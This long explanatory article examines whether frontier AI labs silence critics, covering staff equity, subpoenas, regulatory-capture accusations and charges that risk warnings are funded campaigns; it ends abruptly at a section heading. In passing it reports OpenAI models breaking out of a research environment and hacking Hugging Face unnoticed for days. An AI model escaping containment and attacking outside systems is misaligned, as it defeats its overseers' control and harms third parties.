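# Do AI companies silence critics? Staff motives and industry influence on the debate about AI risk

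## What is alleged, and who gains from what

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their current and former employees and outside critics disagree publicly about AI risk, which includes current harms, such as fraud, and the possibility that people lose control of future systems. Much of the disagreement is about motive. Some people who warn of catastrophe say the labs put profit ahead of safety and make life hard for staff who object. Some who doubt the warnings say the labs, and the charities that fund safety research, spread fear because it is good for business. Here, a critic is anyone who publicly faults a lab's conduct or claims, whether they think the labs understate or overstate the danger.

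### Three separate claims

People who ask whether AI companies silence critics tend to conflate three claims. The first is that companies try to stop or deter particular people from speaking, for example by threatening to sue them or by firing them. The second is that lab employees say, or come to think, whatever is good for their pay. The third is that industry pressure changes what voters, reporters and legislators hear.

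None of these claims implies the others. A lab that makes every departing engineer sign a non-disparagement clause, a contract term forbidding the signer to criticise the company, has tried to silence people. Its current staff may still base their views on the evidence, and if a newspaper gets hold of the contract, the public may hear more criticism than before. Another lab might threaten nobody, but its engineers might own so many shares that they sincerely persuade themselves the product is safe. If no one outside believes them, only the claim about belief is true there. If a third lab's executives honestly think a proposed law is bad and outspend its supporters ten to one on advertising, they may well change the debate without silencing anybody or distorting their own opinions.

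The claims also need different evidence. A contract or a legal demand can show that a company tried to silence someone, but it is weak evidence of what employees believe. Answering a critic, even rudely and at great expense, is not silencing. A chilling effect is harder to classify, because people say less for fear of the consequences, whether or not anyone intended them.

### How labs pay their staff

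Much of a lab employee's pay comes as equity, mostly in two forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option, so it is worth whatever the share has gained since. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once the employee has worked for a set time. Promised shares vest when they become the employee's own, and someone who leaves normally loses whatever has not vested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic after four months, told Mills (2026) in an interview for *Scoop* that nothing vests there for the first six months.

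Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 made the size of its employees' stake public. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) draws on the prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares. The prospectus lists options over about 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units for another 1.03 billion. At the offer price of $83, the two pools came to $232.5 billion, or a mean of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. The mean doesn't show what a typical employee held, because the prospectus has no breakdown by employee. The restricted stock units also had not vested, and option holders still had to pay an average of $2.91 a share to use their options, plus tax.

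Estimates of how much employees hold come from models. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports estimates from the website Hill.com that nearly every employee is a millionaire on paper, up to 2,800 have more than $10 million, and 600 early employees have more than $100 million. *Anthropic's IPO Made 5,100 Employees Paper Millionaires* (Faisal, 2026) cites CNBC for a lower count of at least 400 in that top group. If about half the staff hold more than $10 million, the median holding is roughly $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. Each of the seven co-founders has more than $20 billion.

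A hypothetical employee with 50,000 vested options at the average exercise price and 50,000 unvested restricted stock units would have a holding worth about $9.6 million at $97.17, the closing price on the first day. If she published a warning that cut the share price by 1%, she would lose about $97,000. If she lost her job before the restricted units vested, she would lose $4.9 million, fifty times as much. Few employees can move the share price of a company this size, so for most of them any financial pressure to stay quiet comes much more from wanting to keep the job than from wanting to protect the share price. That pressure eases as equity vests, unless the company keeps granting more.

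Shares in a private company are also hard to sell. OpenAI is still private, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it would not list in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. Its staff rely mainly on tender offers, organised sales in which the company or outside investors buy employees' shares at a set price. By August 2026 OpenAI had reportedly bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Earlier sales came to $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion, and $1.5 billion in 2024. Staff who hold these shares need the company's cooperation to sell them, even after they leave.

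A listing loosens that hold. Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares immediately, under a rule that *Anthropic-Börsengang* (MOZ, 2026) describes as rare. Some of them may have been waiting for the listing. According to 金融界, in a sale earlier in the year, staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because they expected a better price later.

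### What raises or lowers a lab's value

EconoTimes put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price (*Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026), and Free Press Journal put it at nearly $1.8 trillion on the first day of trading (*Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Investors who pay such prices are paying for profits that are years away. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Cameron that Anthropic must now grow into "a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

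Public fear can cut that value. An interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says it could do so through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also warned them that its stance on safety could bring "political backlash", a phrase Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

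But fear can also help AI companies. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) sets out the sceptics' argument that talk of enormous danger excites investors, and that public worry produces rules so expensive to follow that new companies cannot compete. This is a theory of regulatory capture, in which firms turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. The arithmetic is plausible. A rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take about 0.15% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that EconoTimes gives for Anthropic over nine months, but it would bankrupt a start-up with $20 million in the bank.

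But a cap on the computing power used in training, or a government veto over releases, would hurt the leading companies most, and smaller competitors might gain. Whether regulation helps or hurts a big lab depends on the bill, so we can infer very little about a lab's interests from its support for "regulation" in general.

A stock market listing adds a daily share price and a legal risk. US securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements and omissions in its prospectus, which gives its lawyers a reason to disclose every danger, while its bankers want the shares to sell. Readers of Anthropic's prospectus had opposite impressions. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company seeking to go public, since they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company wanted to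 sound normal and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Both may be right. Nolan was comparing the document with what other companies tell investors, but it looks tamer beside what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so one cannot simply equate its interest with its share price. The law obliges it to weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, but largely lets the people in charge decide how much weight each gets. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders, however, hold 50.1% of the votes on most other questions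 that go to stockholders.

### Who else has a stake

Nvidia makes the chips on which labs train their models. It also joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing, Faisal reports. Anthropic alone has committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, according to EconoTimes, so a chipmaker stands to lose from almost any slowdown, whichever lab it hits. Nvidia's interest is therefore clearer than a lab's, while Google's is less clear because it competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's venture firm, is among the financial investors. It invested $435 million in Anthropic and now has a stake worth around $7 billion, according to Cameron.

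An AI lab gains when the public distrusts a competitor. Elon Musk, who owns a lab, called the alarm over safety in September 2026 a "psy op (for lack of a better term)", and Ough notes his ownership in the sentence that quotes him.

The charities that fund work on AI safety also have interests. Coefficient Giving distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gets part of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Both men are investors in Anthropic. According to Ough, they say they invested to help steer a company that presented itself as the responsible alternative to OpenAI. It is unclear how owning shares would influence them, since they lose money if fear of AI ruins Anthropic but gain if it leads to rules that protect the company. The employees of such charities have a clearer interest, because their grants last only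 as long as donors think the danger is serious.

Government regulates AI companies, buys from them and sometimes opposes them. Officials can punish a company for its position on AI risk, just as a company can punish an employee. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a security risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) in June that there was regulatory risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic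 warns in its prospectus that the fight could badly damage its reputation however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

### Four ways an interest can affect what people say

A person's interest in an outcome may not affect what they say. If it does, it can do so in four ways, only one of which requires lying.

A deliberate misstatement is a statement the speaker knows to be false. For example, a spokesperson reads a report that a model broke out of its test environment, then tells journalists that no such test took place.

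Motivated reasoning is sincerely reaching the conclusion one has reason to want. For example, an engineer with unvested shares might read an alarming study and a reassuring one, spend the weekend looking for errors in the alarming study, and accept the other without checking it. Every error she finds may be real, but her judgment is still biased because she checked only the study she had reason to doubt.

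A selection effect arises when a group shares a view because people who already held it joined or stayed. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers think its work is too dangerous to continue, and 20 of those 30 resign. The share of worried researchers drops from 30% to 12.5%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Self-censorship is withholding a view to avoid bad consequences. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI risk (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Hinton said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly, so his departure is not an example of silencing. An employee can also hold back out of loyalty or tact.

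Removing the financial incentive does not affect all four in the same way. Someone who was lying or keeping quiet to protect the value of their shares can stop once they sell them. A person who reasoned their way to a comfortable belief may keep it for years, and selling shares does not change the makeup of a group formed by selection. Company pressure can contribute to more than one of these at once. For example, a lab that fires a dissenter removes one worried person from the staff and teaches the rest to be careful. All four can also occur among critics. A charity that works on extinction risk attracts people who already fear extinction, and an employee there who comes to doubt the danger has a financial reason not to say so.

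### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

Lichtenberg gives the dates of the resignations from 2023 to September 2026 and of the July 2026 letter.

- December 2020: Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, leaves after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models; Gebru says that Google fired her, and Google says that she resigned.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI, and Vox reveals exit contracts that put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they refused to sign a non-disparagement clause.
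- August 2025: Technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back a new super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates.
- October 2025: An employee of the nonprofit Encode says publicly that OpenAI has served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".
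- February 2026: President Trump says that he has told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- July 2026: More than 1,100 employees of frontier labs ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, in a post that draws more than 100 million views.
- November 2026: Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq.

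## Three charges that money drives the debate

People who believe that money drives the debate about AI risk disagree about how. Some say labs hide the danger, some say labs exaggerate it, and others say rich donors fund the warnings. Many of the people who make these charges have money or influence at stake themselves, so their motives are also open to question.

### Labs play the danger down and quiet people who raise it

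Encode and the Midas Project, two small American advocacy groups, make this charge, as do some former lab employees. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, accused OpenAI of "trying to intimidate critics into silence". OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees, while the group was campaigning for SB 53, a California bill on the safety practices of the largest AI developers. In his post, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said it was terrifying to go up against "the highest-valued private company in the world".

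Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, received a nearly identical subpoena, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. In an interview that Landymore reported for Futurism, Johnston said it was "a bit scary" to know that OpenAI "has your address and has shown up and has questions for you". He also discusses the subpoena in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. Jacob Coxon made a broader complaint when he left Anthropic in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked. Ough quotes him as accusing both of "gambling with our lives".

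The theory behind these complaints is that a lab that sells to hospitals, banks and governments could lose customers, and perhaps its freedom to train new models, if people came to think its products were dangerous. Its staff see failed tests before anyone else does, and its managers decide what to publish. Most of the people who share that knowledge depend on the lab for a salary or for shares, and the outside groups that question them have small budgets and few lawyers. If a few dozen well-informed people decide that speaking isn't worth the trouble, the lab may never face a public argument about risk.

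This theory is hard to test, partly because successful silencing leaves little trace. The public learned of OpenAI's exit contracts in 2024 because the attempt to keep former staff quiet had partly failed. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. Nobody can say how many others there are, and that uncertainty is not evidence that there are many.

OpenAI denies the charge. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company sent the subpoenas as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. He said Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case, and OpenAI wanted to learn of any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that sending a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the company had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards".

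### The comparison with tobacco

People who make the first charge often compare AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953 the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, because scientists had linked smoking to disease and the government might act. Kayser-Bril (2026) writes in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that they decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly. The industry then paid for research for decades and used the remaining uncertainty to argue against regulation. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the line "Doubt is our product". The companies never had to prove that cigarettes were safe, because delaying restrictions was enough to keep sales going.

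Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023) compared AI companies to tobacco companies early on. It argued that tech companies had infiltrated the universities that study AI, with little regard for "potentially catastrophic downsides". AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* adds that AI research was fairly open for decades but has become much more secretive since 2020, which makes it harder for outsiders to check companies' claims about their own models. In 2026, Abeba Birhane and colleagues compared AI companies' efforts to shape regulation with those of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries. According to TUN's *Study*, they want binding rules on how officials may deal with industry representatives.

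The comparison with tobacco works best for harms that researchers can already count. In a March 2026 trial over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products, the companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products, which is close to what cigarette makers used to say. The comparison is much weaker for human extinction. Cigarette companies had to cast doubt on a growing body of statistics on deaths. Nobody has statistics on extinction by AI, so there would be plenty of doubt about that risk even if no company had ever paid to create any.

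The two industries' public statements also differ. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A defender of the first charge can answer that a sentence about the distant future does a lab almost no harm, while an honest account of last month's failed test might lose it a customer. That is fair, but it narrows the charge to particular products and incidents.

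### Labs play the danger up

In April 2026, Kayser-Bril of the German watchdog AlgorithmWatch used the tobacco story to reach the opposite conclusion from Jacobin's. He argues that social media companies still copy the cigarette makers when someone sues them, but that AI executives have reversed the method by talking about threats that have not yet appeared instead of asking for more evidence of current harm. He points out that even the nuclear industry always minimised the chance of a catastrophe.

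The charge combines several mechanisms, and some may operate without the others. One is that warnings can serve as advertising. If a company says its model could threaten civilisation, customers may conclude that it is capable enough to handle their accounts, and investors may conclude that its owner will become very rich. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. Journalists reported that it was too dangerous to release, and OpenAI released it nine months later. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims about its technology but treats them as a cause for fear instead of admiration.

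The advertising theory faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people dismissed the story as promotion. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls that ridiculous, since OpenAI lost control of its models and did not notice for several days, and the police became involved. The newsletter concedes that OpenAI might gain by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but doubts that the gain is worth the damage. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause parts of its training for two weeks, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. A company can still try to benefit from an accident it did not want, so a boastful press release afterwards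 would be weak evidence that it had staged the accident.

Another mechanism is to divert attention from current problems. Kayser-Bril writes that in 2023 European politicians were working on discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and that the draft AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, threatened the companies' profits. In his account, talk of extinction made those problems look small and made the companies look like the only ones able to control what they had built. He cites official US and European papers from 2016 and 2021 that did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, was repeating the wording of the statement on extinction, and she then praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed.

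Some of Kayser-Bril's evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites an open letter of March 2023 that called for a moratorium on new language models, and stresses that none of the executives who signed it stopped work. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it. Musk did, and he was starting a rival lab at the time, so the letter is better evidence about him than about the companies he was trying to catch. And when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, it kept rules on discrimination and other present harms and added new duties for the makers of the most powerful models. If the labs were talking about the future to escape regulation, the Act increased it instead. Kayser-Bril writes that executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, with no need to conspire.

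### Earlier versions of the second charge, 2023

AI ethics researchers were among the first to make the diversion argument. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, replied to the moratorium letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype". They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, copied data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They were defending a field that competed with extinction risk for attention and money, and they had also worked on those harms for years before the letter appeared.

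In June of that year the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Yandle had observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws removed their competition. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are the people who sincerely worry about AI, and the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies. Because he grants that some of the alarm is sincere, his theory is harder to refute than a claim that everyone is lying.

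Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The same week, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was giving away its own models at the time, so it stood to lose as much from restrictions on open models as the accused companies stood to gain.

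Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit the theory of a big-company conspiracy. He is right about his own case, which shows that some people warn of the threat without a commercial motive. But it doesn't show what motivates the companies, and under Yandle's theory the "bootleggers", who support regulation for profit, benefit from sincere advocates like Hinton.

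### Regulatory capture, and David Sacks's quarrel with Anthropic

The idea of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who wrote that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes him, adds that capture is more likely when technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI has all of these features. Large labs would supposedly benefit because audits, lawyers and safety reports have fixed costs that can ruin a start-up but hardly affect a large lab. On this theory, fear of AI has to come first, because no legislator would impose such costs on a technology that seemed harmless.

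On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about AI systems that show signs of being aware of their own situation. He took these signs as a symptom of something inside the systems that nobody can fully explain or predict, and called it "inherently very scary" (Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*). The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

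Clark found the attack "perplexing", since Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Dario Amodei responded at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would only hurt itself by damaging them.

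The exemption is a good answer to the charge as Sacks worded it, because a start-up with no duties under a law cannot go bankrupt complying with it. The point about customers is weaker. Most of those start-ups build products on Anthropic's models, and a company can value such customers while hoping that nobody new starts training models to compete with its own. A revenue-based exemption also doesn't protect medium-sized rivals above the threshold. Suppose a rule costs every company above it $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $510 million would spend almost a tenth of it on compliance, while Anthropic would spend a small fraction of 1%. The place to look for regulatory capture is therefore the second tier of AI developers and the companies about to enter it.

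*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking". Albergotti also noted that the accusation was convenient for some of Anthropic's competitors and for people in the White House who wanted AI to move faster.

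The argument resumed in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had helped turn the public against AI, which was stirring up opposition to data centres and making business harder for the whole industry. Sacks repeated that Amodei was using fear to win regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with. The two complaints are hard to reconcile. If fear is keeping AI companies from building the data centres they need, it hurts Anthropic too, and the regulation would have to be worth a great deal to Anthropic to make up for that.

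Amodei replied on X that his company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller ones. Sacks answered that any regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would wait in long lines while China ignored the rules. Kahn, who reported the exchange, thought Sacks was offering a false choice. He wrote that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. His example suggests that a fixed cost by itself does not produce a monopoly. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so AI may have fewer small competitors to begin with.

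*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks instead told the labs to slow down if they were worried and to stop asking for anything in return, and that he wanted to discipline them through product liability rather than a system of approvals. That month he also told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

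On 30 November Amodei called for a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside the labs and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The law would let the government block training or release. Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He objected in particular to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, which he put at about a hundredth of what the leading models use (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

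That objection is stronger than his objection to SB 53. If the leading models keep growing and the threshold stays where it is, more and more ordinary developers will cross it. But the plan also includes terms that a company seeking regulatory capture had reason to leave out. An industry that accepts federal regulation usually wants preemption in return, which stops states from passing stricter laws. It may also want protection from lawsuits for companies that follow the rules. Amodei rejected both, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him with approval. He wrote that federal law should be mostly a floor and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability. In October 2025 he had said that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, so his position on preemption had moved away from what a captured regulator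 would offer him.

Amodei (2026) also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, who supports the proposed rules, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

Even a sincere proposal can serve the person who makes it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) granted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, made a similar point from the left, arguing that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. On this view, who writes the thresholds matters more than whether Amodei is sincere.

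Rules that are too strict for small companies are only one form of capture, and many scholars who study capture worry about other forms. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for a 2024 paper, and the experts mainly feared that companies would use their influence to get weak rules, no rules or rules that neglected some harms.

### The critics are a funded campaign

The third charge is aimed at the people who warn about AI risk. In October 2023 the *Politico* reporter Brendan Bordelon described how the Horizon Institute for Public Service paid the salaries of fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon is a nonprofit that got much of its money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Some of Bordelon's interviewees feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to the risk of extinction and away from present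 harms, and steer it toward licences that would favour the leading labs. Horizon says that it is nonpartisan and that fellows work for the offices that host them.

Two months later Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for more AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Both sides of the argument were therefore funding staff for congressional offices, which had little money for technical staff and were glad to accept people whose salaries someone else paid. If paying a fellow's salary buys influence, it presumably does so for companies as well as charities.

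Andreessen had already made the charge more bluntly in June 2023, when he wrote that some AI safety experts were "paid to be doomers". *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, published in September 2026 by the Foundation for Freedom Online, extended the accusation to a whole system. The foundation campaigns against what it regards as censorship of social media. According to the foundation, labs commission evaluations, safety organisations produce alarming incidents, charities subsidise journalists who write about them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators and regulators more power. The foundation adds that investors in the labs also fund the institutions that assess them.

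The article identifies a real problem if the same small group defines the danger, measures it and then applies to be the referee. But much of the article is about associations. It says that the head of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has advocated open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact makes a METR evaluation more or less accurate. METR says it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits.

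Ough quotes posts on X about Coxon's resignation by the researcher Parker Thayer, who offered a more specific version of the charge. Thayer found that accounts belonging to people who expect AI to cause human extinction had shared Coxon's post in its first minutes, when attention can decide how widely a platform shows a post. He concluded that this was the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. He also found the timing suspicious because the post appeared close to the introduction of a radical AI bill.

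Coxon had written in the post, "This is not a marketing stunt." The newsletter Obsolete replied to the theory by arguing that no astroturf campaign, meaning one that imitates a grassroots movement, could collect more than 100 million views in a day. If money could buy that, it argued, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is persuasive about the 100 million views, but Thayer's evidence concerned the first few minutes. People who share the same worry, follow one another online and know that a friend is about to resign would share the post just as quickly without being paid. Only evidence of payments or instructions would distinguish a paid campaign from friends sharing the post on their own.

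OpenAI has made its own version of the charge. Kwon wrote that several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns in support of Musk's opposition to OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston answered that his group was 19 months old, had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and had said Musk ran his own lab so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison" (*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*). Financial records could settle whether Musk funded the group, which makes this exchange unusually useful. The charges are also linked, because a lab that believes its critics are a rival's front has a reason to demand their records, and the critics will then call the demand an attempt to silence them.

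### Opposite predictions

The first two charges lead to opposite expectations about how a lab will behave.

| Situation | A lab that gains by playing risk down | A lab that gains by playing risk up |
|---|---|---|
| One of its models escapes from a test | Delays or softens the report | Publicises it |
| A researcher resigns with a warning | Discourages or disputes the warning | Welcomes the attention |
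| An outside study finds the danger exaggerated | Promotes the study | Disputes it |
| Congress considers strict rules for frontier models | Opposes them | Supports them if rivals will suffer more |

Evidence for one charge is therefore often evidence against the other. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in April 2026, after personal attacks on industry leaders, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane asked them to tone down their rhetoric, which is strange if the company profits from alarm. On 30 November Amodei, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published calls for limits on AI, and Hassabis endorsed a proposed global pact the same day. Companies trying to keep everyone calm would be unlikely to do this. Their warnings also hurt them politically. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI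 leaders as an increasing political liability in Washington.

Both charges could be true if they apply to different companies, or if one company tells different audiences different things, which sometimes happens. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license powerful AI models. The next month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act, and had argued in a 2022 paper that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and in November 2026 he was asking for shared limits again.

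Public Citizen, an American consumer watchdog, made the accusation against the whole industry when dozens of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter of AI-driven cyberattacks. The companies wanted governments to pay for cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to "capable defensive AI", which some of them sell. JB Branch of Public Citizen said the industry could not "fight tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then "cry for help" (Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*).

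Behaviour like this can also be honest. Someone might believe that GPT-3 was fairly harmless but that a much more capable successor would not be, and so oppose strict rules for the first while wanting the second to require a licence. The theory that labs tell two audiences different things is useful only if its proponents specify beforehand what each audience will hear. One version is that labs warn loudly about distant catastrophes, for which nobody can sue them, and say as little as possible about harms to current customers. If a lab published damaging evidence about its own best-selling product, that would count against this version. Another version is that labs endorse regulation in speeches and fight it in private, which their lobbying documents could confirm or refute.

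Without such commitments, the theory fits whatever a lab does. It can explain a warning as advertising, silence as hiding something, support for a bill as an attempt to capture the regulator, and opposition as greed. Someone who reasons this way, and cannot say whether warning or silence is more profitable, ought to expect a warning only about half the time. Someone who thinks the lab's leaders are sincerely worried might expect one nine times in ten. A warning is therefore evidence for the second view, even though the first can also explain it.

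Sacks proposed something close to a test of the labs' sincerity when he told them to slow down without asking for anything. VandeHei and Allen report that in November Amodei disclosed a six-week delay in the initial training of Anthropic's next model. The delay is only modest evidence of sincerity, because six weeks is short and the company was still asking for legislation. But someone who calls the delay a publicity stunt, and would have called the lack of one proof of bad faith, can't learn anything about Anthropic's motives from its actions.

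## The case that the disagreement is honest

Perhaps most people who argue about AI risk believe what they say. There are no statistics on extinction by AI, so well-informed people rely on different analogies and hunches, and they would probably disagree even if no one paid them.

### What founders believed before they had shares

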